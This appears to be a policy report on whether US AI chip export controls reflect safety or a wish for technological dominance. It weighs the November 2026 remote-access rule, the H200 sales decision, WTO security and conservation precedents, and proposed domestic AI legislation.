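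Gupta and Reddie call the result outside the United States "security-through-scarcity". Countries in the Global South that cannot build their own computing infrastructure come to depend on software and cloud services from richer countries. Foreign suppliers also sell these countries' governments surveillance systems that need too little computing power to fall under the controls. The policy therefore disadvantages people in those countries while doing little about the AI most likely to harm them.

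Gupta and Reddie also explain how a security policy could become an industrial one without anybody lying. Washington never defined precisely which harm the controls were meant to prevent, so officials could change the rules without showing that the danger had changed. When the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on American industry and the effect on diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie likewise interpret the decision to sell H200s to China as a negotiation over commercial interests labelled "security".

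The two researchers do not oppose American leadership in AI. They want a US standards agency to test what AI systems can do with different combinations of data, algorithms and chips. The Commerce Department would then adjust its export thresholds to match the results. This would make it harder for companies to define security in their own interest, but other countries would still depend on US decisions.

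On-chip controls raise the same worry in a stronger form, because they would continue to work after the sale. Vipra warns of function creep in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, published by an Oxford journal of international affairs. Function creep occurs when a government gradually extends a power beyond its original purpose. For example, police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. A government able to monitor chips and switch them off could use that power against computing it finds inconvenient, or to favour some companies over others. Vipra argues that because every leading AI chip relies on American technology at some stage, the United States could impose such controls worldwide by making them a condition of export.

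Advocates of on-chip controls reply that the technology could help rival states to trust each other. In a 2024 report quoted by Vipra, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that verification built into chips would make more international agreements possible. Vipra answers that other countries could not know whether the United States was also making chips without the controls, or had built in secret access for itself. Vipra adds that, according to research on international relations, states need some trust before they can reach an agreement. The objection is strongest against a mechanism that one country designs and imposes alone, and would be weaker if other countries could inspect the chips and the factories that make them.

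### Beijing's objection

China's complaint is about how the United States invokes national security, not about AI safety. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS published the remote-access rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of repeatedly overstretching the concept of national security. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused it of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law to conduct in other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) records that the ministry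 had made a similar accusation in June, when Washington moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules.

Vipra writes that China also filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, accusing the United States of using controls meant for global security and non-proliferation to protect its commercial lead. So Beijing disputes the description that Belfield offers in defence of the controls.

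The Cairo Review gives some support to the charge of overstretch, arguing that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, and that no government would let military-linked companies process sensitive data in foreign data centres. Defenders of the controls can reply that a company could train a general-purpose model abroad without military data, then copy the weights home for the army to adapt. BIS also exempted systems that only recommend products or content, which suggests some effort to spare ordinary commerce.

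According to VOA, the Commerce Department defends the rule by saying it brings remote access closer in line with existing controls on physical shipments. That explains why a Chinese company should not be able to rent a chip it is not allowed to buy, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the controls on buying were already too broad.

The Cairo Review also argues that the controls block progress on an international safety regime, since no guardrails can work globally without China. The controls have not blocked progress entirely, because the American and Chinese governments discussed AI guardrails at their May 2026 summit while the controls were in force. They may still make wider agreements harder to reach.

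Anyone asking what Washington intended in November 2026 also has to decide whose intention counts. According to VOA, BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and President Trump spoke of "two different views" within his administration, one friendlier and one more willing to risk confrontation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought the rule was a response to the controversy surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong blamed domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. If either explanation is right, the rule's timing had little to do with a considered plan for safety or supremacy.

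### Countries caught between the two

Governments in the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips reacted more mildly than Beijing. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks, although Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply. Brazil's government considered contesting the rule but was not greatly worried, according to people familiar with its thinking cited in Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

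These reactions could mean that the governments find the rule tolerable, or that they cannot risk a quarrel with their main supplier. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the latter. When deciding on a licence for Brazil, BIS will consider the country's own export controls and how far its authorities cooperate with the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chips, or a lower position in the American export-control system.

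The exemption for American companies is the clearest evidence for the claim about effect. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule will affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Customers who rent from an American cloud provider will notice it less. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, adds that the rule could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy. The rule therefore gives people in these countries a reason to rent computing power from an American company instead of building their own.

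BIS could defend the exemption on enforcement grounds, since a company with an American parent is easier to investigate and punish if its chips go missing. That may well be the real reason. Still, the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The rule is too new to know how many customers will switch.

Two Brazilian commentators illustrate the difference between effect and intent. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the security justification is serious and that no country has to give strategic technology to its adversaries, but objects that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. The economist Igor Lucena, quoted in Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*, suspects a hidden motive: American annoyance at Brazil's regulation of large technology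 companies and at its government's criticism of Washington.

Lucena's theory does not explain why four Southeast Asian countries are on the same list. But Hendrichs says most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years went through Southeast Asia, which makes Brazil's inclusion harder to explain than theirs. BIS could weaken Lucena's case by publishing its evidence of diversion through Brazil.

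### Dominance by selling

A country can dominate a technology by selling it as well as by refusing to sell it, though so far the critics have mostly objected to refusals. Customers who buy American chips write software for them, train staff to use them and plan to buy the next generation. Changing supplier becomes more expensive each year, and the US government can threaten to cut off supplies, which it can't do to a country it has already cut off.

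Buying American chips can make a country dependent on the United States even when it wants more independence. Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", a term it coined for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. The AI Now Institute sees the campaign as an attempt to expand Nvidia's market, since governments that build national data centres need chips. These countries rely less on American cloud companies but may rely just as much on an American chipmaker.

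US policy combines sales with restrictions. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, it said it wanted to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. In the same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Under that approach, Chinese companies would remain customers but would always buy older chips than their American competitors.

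Refusing to sell may even weaken American dominance in the long run. The controls may push China to develop its own chip industry, and Vipra argues that they have also led other countries to invest in theirs. India, China and the European Union have all supported RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that reduces reliance on licensed technology. A government that wanted lasting dominance and had no interest in safety could therefore have good reasons to sell.

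When the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China, it loosened a control, but it may still have been seeking dominance. The sales do not prove that it was, because the wish for revenue could explain them just as well. If critics count both a refusal to sell and a decision to sell as signs that the US seeks dominance, no American policy could prove them wrong. They need to say in advance which sales a government worried about catastrophe would allow and which it would refuse.

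## How far a rule's design can reveal its purpose

Each of the four tests infers motive, which nobody can observe directly, from something anyone can check, such as whether a rule exempts American companies. Judges in trade disputes have long made similar inferences, and their rulings are a good guide to the method's limits.

### Why stated reasons settle little

It is hard to tell a rule's purpose from what officials say, because they usually give several reasons at once. In 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, said that new chip controls would impede China's military modernisation, its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights (quoted in Jaffe, 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). The first aim could come from a wish to stay ahead of a military rival, and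 the second from a wish to prevent mass harm.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS writes its rules, treats American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. An official who wants that leadership for its own sake can therefore truthfully cite national security, which makes it harder to tell safety-motivated controls from dominance-motivated ones.

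Officials worried about catastrophe and officials seeking dominance would both cite "national security", so the phrase is almost no evidence of which motive an official has. A statement is better evidence when it gives up a convenient excuse. The Trump administration's announcement that it wanted "global AI dominance" is better evidence of its aims than repeated references to security would be.

Even a frank statement of purpose shows only the aims of the people who made it. The Biden administration wrote the October 2022 controls and the Trump administration kept much of them, so governments with different public aims have used much of the same text. Several agencies also contributed to the November 2026 rule, and the president described two views within his administration.

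### How trade judges infer purpose

The World Trade Organization (WTO) appoints a small panel to judge each dispute, and these panels face this problem whenever a government gives a respectable reason for a trade barrier. In the leading case, Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made almost entirely in Japan, much more lightly than whisky, brandy and other drinks that competed with it. Trade rules forbid governments to tax competing products differently in a way that protects domestic producers.

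In 1996 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against Japan without asking what its legislators had intended. "This is not an issue of intent," it wrote. A tax that protects domestic producers breaks WTO rules even if no legislator meant it to protect them. The judges thought they could usually detect protection from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure", and that a very large tax difference might be enough evidence.

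Weiss concludes from the ruling, in *WTO Law Domestic Regulation*, that legislative purpose is irrelevant in such cases, even when it is inferred from the law itself. The Appellate Body was thus deciding something closer to the critics' claim about effect than to their claim about intent. The four tests infer aims from the same kind of evidence, which takes more inference and is less certain.

WTO panels do take that step when a government's defence depends on its purpose. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, describes a January 2026 ruling on American clean-energy tax credits, which included a bonus for projects built with domestic steel, iron and components. The United States admitted that the bonuses broke WTO rules, but argued that they protected American public morals against Chinese practices such as forced labour and the theft of trade secrets. To use that defence, it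 had to show that it had designed the bonuses to protect public morals.

The panel first read the text of the measures, which tied them to economic and security concerns but did not mention morals. It then considered how they would work in practice. A company that bought Chinese steel would miss a bonus, but nothing in the scheme expressed disapproval of the purchase, and a company might choose American steel simply to save money. The panel also held Washington's own conduct against it. The United States said its morals condemned unfair competition, yet its executive orders had granted subsidies and intervened in markets to restore American dominance in certain industries.

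The four tests apply this way of reasoning to chip controls, but they do not come from a published list. They combine ideas from different places:

- The own-developer test compares what a government demands of others with what it does itself, as the tax-credit panel did, and as WTO judges did when they asked whether China's limits on rare-earth exports had a counterpart at home.
- The authority test grows out of Vipra's objection that other countries could not check how the United States used on-chip controls.
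- The threshold test answers Gupta and Reddie's complaint that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent.
- The exchange test has a model in nuclear non-proliferation, where countries that renounce nuclear weapons are promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

Nobody has tried the full set of tests on past controls whose real motives later became known, so any estimate of how well they work together is a judgement.

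### A security claim under review

Governments justify chip controls on national security grounds, and they resist outside review of such claims. The first WTO panel to review one reported in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It required lorries and trains to enter through Belarus rather than directly from Ukraine, and it barred some goods altogether.

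Russia relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. The article allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the words "it considers" left the whole matter to Russia's judgment. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the claim.

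Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the panel's reasoning, which divides the matter into three parts:

1. The panel decides for itself whether there is a war or other emergency. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count.
2. The government decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith. It may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely it has to explain what it is protecting.
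3. The government also decides whether its measures are necessary, provided they are at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests. A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly have adopted it for that reason.

Russia passed the panel's test. The United Nations General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and the restrictions concerned the border where the conflict was. Russia had said little about which interests it was protecting, but the panel found its explanation "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances.

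Good faith in this sense means only that security could have been the aim. *Separating the political from the economic* (2021) analysed the economics of the dispute and found "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions. It criticised the panel's plausibility reasoning as circular but accepted that the findings fitted Article XXI's drafting. If its economic analysis is right, a government can have a strong commercial motive and still pass the good-faith test.

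Failing such an easy test reveals much more than passing it. In a 2020 case described by Jaffe, Saudi Arabia had refused to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster that was pirating programmes licensed by a Qatari network. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had a genuine interest in preventing terrorism. But it could not see how letting the piracy continue served that interest, especially since the victims included companies with no connection to Qatar.

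### Where China's case stands

In its December 2022 WTO complaint about the chip controls (DS615), China argues largely from their design. According to Jaffe, China says that the controls cover civilian goods, that the US control list has 2,800 items while international control regimes cover about 1,800, and that exports to other countries get a presumption of approval that exports to China do not. China also quotes the 2018 Act's passage about leadership. It concludes that the controls are a disguised restriction on trade and that the security exception cannot justify them.

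No panel had taken up the case by April 2026, when Jaffe's article appeared. China had amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The US Trade Representative's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and has no entry later than February 2023.

If a panel hears the case, Jaffe expects the United States to show fairly easily that it has a security interest and that restricting chips is a plausible way to protect it. Proving an emergency would be harder. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected American claims of an emergency in disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong case the panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between the countries. Jaffe calls the legality of the chip controls "a surprisingly close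 call".

The result might therefore depend on how bad relations between Washington and Beijing were, which has little to do with why Washington adopted the controls. An American victory would also not show that the controls are safety-motivated. A government's essential security interests include keeping a military advantage over a rival, and a control built for that purpose is dominance-motivated as this report uses the term.

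Any ruling might also have no practical effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for six years, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports the 100th instance. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States has appealed the tax-credit ruling, according to the headline of SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a news item republished by a Shanghai university.

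The United States would prefer that WTO panels did not review security claims at all. In 1947, when governments were drafting the security exception, an American delegate warned against wording so broad that countries could pursue commercial aims "under the guise of security". *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed that a panel should only note that a government had invoked the exception. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024, though it emphasised that affected countries could still seek compensation for lost trade. The agreement between two administrations with very different AI policies is poor evidence of motive, because a government with sincere security concerns would also not want foreign judges to assess them.

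### How much one feature should count

The difference between an easy test and a hard one can be put in numbers. A feature of a rule is evidence for one motive over another only if it is more likely under that motive, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely. Statisticians call the comparison a likelihood ratio:

odds of safety after seeing the feature = odds before × (probability of the feature under a safety motive ÷ its probability under a dominance motive)

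A reader might start out thinking that safety and dominance are equally likely motives for a rule, then learn whether the rule exempts the controlling state's own developers. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What the rule does | Probability under a safety motive | Probability under a dominance motive | Conclusion, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
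| Exempts domestic developers | 0.6 | 0.95 | 61% for dominance |
| Binds domestic developers | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% for safety |

The 0.6 reflects the many innocent reasons for an exemption. A government that sincerely fears a catastrophe may have no legal power over its own companies, may lack the votes to get it, or may plan to regulate them under another law. Since an exemption is common under both motives, it raises the probability of a dominance motive only from 50% to 61%. A rule that binds domestic developers has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or eight to one in favour of safety, which raises the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 89%.

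A government that binds its own companies sends what economists call a costly signal, an act that someone with the other motive would rarely find worthwhile. A government trying to keep its companies ahead would lose much of what it wanted by restraining them. Passing the own-developer test is therefore stronger evidence of motive than failing it. Almost any government can pass the WTO's plausibility test, so failing that test is stronger evidence than passing it.

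However, the rule must place a real burden on American companies to be strong evidence of a safety motive. A government seeking dominance could readily accept a rule that binds those companies on paper but sets a limit none of them will reach for years. If the chance of its doing so were 0.2 instead of 0.05, passing the same test would bring the reader's probability of a safety motive to only 67%. Governments that know which features critics look for also have a reason to include them in forms that sacrifice little.

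The conclusion also depends on what a person believed before looking at the rule. With the original numbers, someone who is 80% confident that the motive is dominance becomes 86% confident on learning that the rule exempts domestic companies. If the rule binds those companies instead, the same person ends up 67% confident that the motive is safety. Two people who start with different views of the US government's motives can therefore agree on every feature of a rule and still disagree about its purpose, unless one of the features is very hard to explain under one of the motives.

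### Why four failures are not four times the evidence

Multiplying the results of all four tests is correct only if, for a given motive, the result of one test doesn't help predict the results of the others. Under that condition, if three tests each had the illustrative numbers above and a control failed all three, multiplying would give an 80% probability that the motive was dominance.

Chip controls don't meet this condition. BIS works under an export-control law, and a rule made under that law will probably leave domestic developers alone, put an American agency in charge of enforcement and depend on where the buyer is. A control can therefore fail the own-developer, authority and threshold tests because of one decision, the government's choice of law. If that choice fully explained all three failures, they would count as one, and the reader's estimate should stay at 61%.

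A government might use export controls because they suit its aim of holding a rival back, or because Congress has passed nothing better and a new statute would take years. Knowing whether officials asked for wider powers would do more to distinguish these explanations than finding another feature of the rule that follows automatically from export law.

A single decision can also lead a rule to pass several tests. A treaty that set up an international inspectorate would probably share authority among its members, bind developers in all of them and offer chips to those that joined. A result is most informative when the government could easily have avoided it given its other decisions, such as when it adds a restriction on its own companies to a law that did not require one.

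### When motives are mixed

Many people would object to inferring a rule's purpose from its design, because a state has no single motive. One official may fear engineered pandemics, another may want to hold back the Chinese army, and a third may be thinking of Nvidia's sales. On this view, there is no point in arguing about which motive was the real one. The calculation above is also too simple because it allows for only two motives. A rule's design might also reflect a wish for revenue or the habits of the agency that drafted it.

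In the dispute over Japan's liquor taxes, the WTO's Appellate Body saw no need to "sort through the many reasons legislators and regulators often have", because it could judge the tax by its structure. Safety-motivated and dominance-motivated controls are likewise defined by the aim that best explains their design, which may not be any particular official's aim. A reader who objects to the word "motive" can still use the tests to judge the rule. For example, a government deciding whether to rely on American chips needs to know whether Washington can cut off the supply unilaterally, whatever the drafters intended.

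Motives still matter for predicting how a government would change its controls. A government that cared mainly about preventing catastrophe would tighten them if an American company built a model as dangerous as anything expected from China, and relax them if China accepted inspections that made its laboratories demonstrably safe. A government that cared mainly about its lead would be reluctant to do either. If a government has both aims, its main motive is the one that would prevail when they conflict.

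Amendments often reveal more about a government's purpose than the original rule does. A government may keep an inherited control because removing it would take effort or cause a dispute, but it has to decide to change one. The January 2026 decision on H200 sales is therefore better evidence of the Trump administration's purpose than the 2022 controls it inherited.

Failing all four tests does not prove that a control was written in bad faith. The people who wrote it may have sincerely feared a catastrophe and had only an export-control law to work with.

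## Do the rules bind the controlling state's own developers?

The own-developer test is whether a control binds the controlling state's own AI developers as it binds foreign ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in Texas as in Shenzhen, so a government that restricts chips because it fears such models has a reason to restrict its own developers too. A government that wants its developers to stay ahead has a reason to leave them unrestricted.

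Binding domestic developers "as it binds foreign ones" could mean applying identical rules or merely imposing some restriction at home. WTO judges settled a similar question in 2014, after China restricted exports of rare earths and said it was conserving them.

### The rare-earths case

Rare earths are 17 elements that manufacturers use in magnets, weapons and clean-energy equipment. Bond and Trachtman (2016), in *China–Rare Earths*, report that China produced about 97% of the world's supply and cut its export quotas by more than half between 2005 and 2010. World prices rose more than sevenfold. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about China's export duties and its export quotas on rare earths and two other metals, tungsten and molybdenum.

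China admitted that the quotas broke the GATT's general rule against export restrictions. It relied on Article XX(g), which allows measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, but only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. China pointed to its caps on how much its producers could extract and process. It added that the quotas signalled to foreign users that they should look for other suppliers, substitutes and recycled metal.

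The complainants answered that an export quota sends domestic users the opposite signal. Suppose Chinese mines produce 100 tonnes, of which Chinese factories buy 60 and foreign factories buy 40. If the government limits exports to 20 tonnes, the mines lower their prices at home to sell more there, and Chinese factories buy 68 tonnes. Output falls to 88 tonnes, which conserves 12, but foreign factories get 20 tonnes less while Chinese factories get 8 more.

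A cap on production doesn't necessarily correct this. If China also capped output at 88 tonnes, its factories would still get 68, up from 60 before the quota. They would get less than before only if the cap were below 80 tonnes. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *China* (2014), the panel that first heard the case likewise found that whether China's caps restrained Chinese users depended on how tight the caps were and how they interacted with the quotas, and that China had no mechanism to make the two work together.

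The quotas appear to have favoured Chinese users. Bond and Trachtman cite expert testimony that the export prices of 24 rare-earth products doubled on average, relative to prices within China, in the six months after China tightened the quotas. The complainants concluded that China wanted to help its own manufacturers and persuade foreign ones to move their factories there.

The panel rejected China's defence in March 2014, largely because the export quotas had no counterpart for Chinese users. The Appellate Body upheld the result in August but rejected the panel's occasional suggestion that Article XX(g) required China to spread the burden of conservation evenly between foreign and domestic users. It held that domestic restrictions must be "real", not merely "on the books", and must reinforce the restriction on trade. It added that a measure that burdened foreigners significantly more would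 have difficulty meeting all the conditions of the exception. China dropped the quotas in 2015.

Bond and Trachtman think the ruling lets a government satisfy the condition about domestic restrictions with a real but light restriction at home while foreigners bear most of the burden. They consider this a gap because they see the condition as a way to check that a government's concern for conservation is authentic. They expect another part of Article XX, which forbids unjustifiable discrimination between countries, to catch most such cases. They would prefer a tax on production, which could conserve the same amount of metal while raising the price equally for every buyer.

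They also argue that the judges were too quick to deny any connection between the quotas and conservation, because an export quota reduces total output. A policy can do some good for the environment even if its main aim is to help domestic industry. Similarly, a chip control could prevent some dangerous models from being built even if the state mainly wanted to protect a lead. The own-developer test helps show which aim better explains a control's design, and evidence that the control reduces risk does not settle that question.

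### Why security law has no such condition

If the United States had to defend its chip controls at the WTO, it would rely on the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which does not require restrictions at home. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that the GATT does not specify which means a government may choose to protect its essential security interests.

This difference makes sense because reducing metal use abroad conserves little if domestic factories use the metal instead, whereas security against an enemy depends on who has the weapons. A country is not expected to disarm its own forces before it refuses to arm a rival.

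Chip controls designed to prevent catastrophe are more like conservation rules than an arms embargo, because certain models are dangerous no matter who trains them. An embargo is the closer comparison when the aim is to preserve military superiority. The United States can leave its own developers unrestricted without breaking any legal duty, but doing so makes its controls look more like an embargo.

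The comparison with conservation is imperfect because some AI developers are more careful than others, whereas a tonne of metal is the same whoever uses it. A government that sincerely considers Chinese developers more reckless could justify stricter rules for them. The Appellate Body's standard allows this because it does not require equal burdens. Applied to chips, it would still require restrictions on domestic developers that have a real effect, address the same danger and work together with those on foreigners.

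In the rare-earths case, the United States wanted a more demanding standard. The Office of the US Trade Representative defended the panel's use of even-handedness and argued that an export restriction and its domestic counterpart should broadly correspond in structure. The United States can consistently apply that standard to conservation and a different one to security. But what it asked of China fairly describes how a government would design a control on a harm that anybody could cause.

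### What export rules require of American developers

Nvidia normally needs no export licence to sell chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, however many chips the company buys and whatever it plans to train.

The November 2026 rule limits Chinese developers even when they rent computing power abroad, by requiring a licence above 12 million aggregate TPP. The National Law Review explains that this includes access through an intermediary, and that BIS expects suppliers to keep records showing whether the data centre's customers have Chinese owners. An American developer could rent a hundred times as much computing power without triggering the requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the rule is meant to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power".

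The export controls do cost American companies money. Nvidia loses sales, and an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia may have to turn away Chinese customers. But the rules restrict these companies as sellers of chips or computing power. China's quotas also reduced Chinese mines' sales, but they benefited the Chinese factories that used the metals. American AI developers are in a similar position to those factories, because when chips are scarce, they may be able to buy the ones Nvidia cannot sell to China.

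The January 2026 rule on H200 sales explicitly protected the supply of chips to American users. According to its text in the Federal Register, a supplier's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. The supplier must also ensure that sales to China do not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.

A supplier that ships a million H200s to American customers could therefore send at most 500,000 to China. If American customers bought two million, the limit for China would rise to a million. A wish to keep China well behind explains this formula better than fear of dangerous models does, because the formula allows China more chips as American developers acquire more, so computing power rises on both sides. The argument that a lead gives American companies time for caution would also explain it better,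 but only if something made them use that time to be cautious.

The November 2026 rule favours American companies even in places where export law does apply. Morrison Foerster notes that in the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, the exemption from the new licences covers only recipients that are headquartered in America or have an American parent company. If a Malaysian telecoms company and an American cloud company built identical data centres in the same town, the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence and wait for a decision, while the American company's supplier would only have to report its shipments.

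BIS justifies the new licences by the risk that chips will be diverted to China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The exemption is compatible with that aim, since companies with American parents are easier to police. It also indicates that the licences address diversion rather than unsafe models, because an American company qualifies by where its headquarters are and doesn't have to show that the models it trains will be safe.

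The fear of diversion doesn't explain why the exemption leaves out companies from allied countries. Some earlier BIS rules treated allied companies more like American ones. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports that under BIS's controls on supercomputing and chipmaking, licence applications had a presumption of approval if the end user had its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of partner countries. A Japanese cloud company operating in Malaysia also answers to a government with its own export controls. BIS may still grant such a company a licence, but its American competitor does not need one.

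The November rule also removed a control that would have applied to American developers' own products. According to Holland & Knight, BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's unenforced restriction on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The restriction could have limited where an American company was allowed to send a dangerous model, but it would not have prevented the company from building one.

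### Can domestic law make up the difference?

A government can restrict its own developers under a different law from the one it uses for exports. The judges in the rare-earths case considered China's production caps even though these were separate from its export quotas, so anyone applying the own-developer test fairly should also look beyond BIS's export rules.

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that apply to American developers. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek fines if they don't. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

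California's duties are real and concern the right danger, but they are much lighter than the restrictions on Chinese developers. A company that publishes its plan and reports its incidents can still buy as many chips as it can afford and train a more powerful model, while a Chinese company may be unable to get the chips at all.

State laws are also weak evidence of the federal government's motives, because state legislatures wrote them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If those laws survive, they will restrain US developers a little more than the federal rules do, but the federal government can't cite laws it tried to overturn as evidence of its own good faith.

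The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is a federal initiative that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It might make companies that keep their promises safer, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By the Appellate Body's standard, it is weaker than a legal restriction that is never enforced.

Foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Anthropic models in June 2026. The suspension directly affected an American developer, which could not serve some of its users. But it separated users by nationality, as export controls do, and restricting who may use a model does not limit what its developer may train next.

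A stronger domestic law could satisfy the test without mentioning chips or exports. For example, Congress could require developers to get permission before training a model that might help someone cause mass harm, and create a regulator willing to refuse it. American developers would then face a real restriction aimed at the same danger. They might still have access to more chips than their Chinese competitors, but the law would limit how they could use those chips.

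Such a law would also fill a gap in the argument that a lead makes caution possible, which is that developers with a lead might still choose not to be cautious. American developers would need permission before using their lead to build more powerful models.

### Proposals that would bind both sides

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, is the bill that comes closest to treating American and foreign developers alike. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the bill would bar companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed safeguards covering AI safety and AI's effects on workers, communities and the environment. It would also bar American suppliers from exporting AI computing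 infrastructure to countries without safeguards of their own.

The bill would stop an American developer from expanding at home for much the same reason it would stop a foreign one from importing chips. The export ban would depend on a country's laws instead of its place on a list of adversaries, so it could apply to an ally as well as to China. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to propose such a bill. Some of the bill's aims, such as keeping electricity affordable, have nothing to do with preventing catastrophe, but they don't favour American developers either.

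The moratorium would still favour the United States in one respect, because existing data centres could keep operating and American companies already have far more computing power than Chinese ones. That advantage would last if construction stopped everywhere, but the moratorium would probably reduce it, because China makes some of its own chips and could keep building while American companies waited. A sincere attempt to bind both sides might therefore leave the restraining country worse off than its rival, which is one reason few governments would try it alone.

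In September 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to restrict developers directly. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban the development of superintelligence in the United States, pause work on certain advanced models, and require companies to get federal authorisation to develop others. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent other countries from developing superintelligence. It could provide the domestic restrictions that the export rules lack, although it is not a chip control.

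Neither bill has become law, so they are evidence of what their sponsors want, not of the US government's motives. They do show that American legislators can write restrictions on American developers. The sponsors had to accept costs to American industry that BIS's rules avoid.

It is less clear whether an operating licence for chips would bind American developers. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, plans to propose one in 2027, according to Infobae (2026), which relays his remarks to MIT Technology Review. Each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The proposal goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors and which would help the government locate chips but not disable them.

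Foster's outline refers to advanced processors in general and leaves open whether chips in American data centres would need a licence. A requirement that applied only to exported chips would let Washington switch off foreign computing power while leaving American developers alone. The control would be much more even-handed than any now in force if it applied to every advanced chip. Even then, it would not restrict American developers in practice if the regulator renewed their licences automatically but made foreign users submit to safety inspections.

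*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends building governance mechanisms into all data-centre AI chips that are subject to export controls. The export-control list covers types of chip, so an H100 is a controlled product even if it is used only in the United States. Manufacturers sell the same types at home and abroad, so on the natural reading of the recommendation, many American developers would own chips with these mechanisms.

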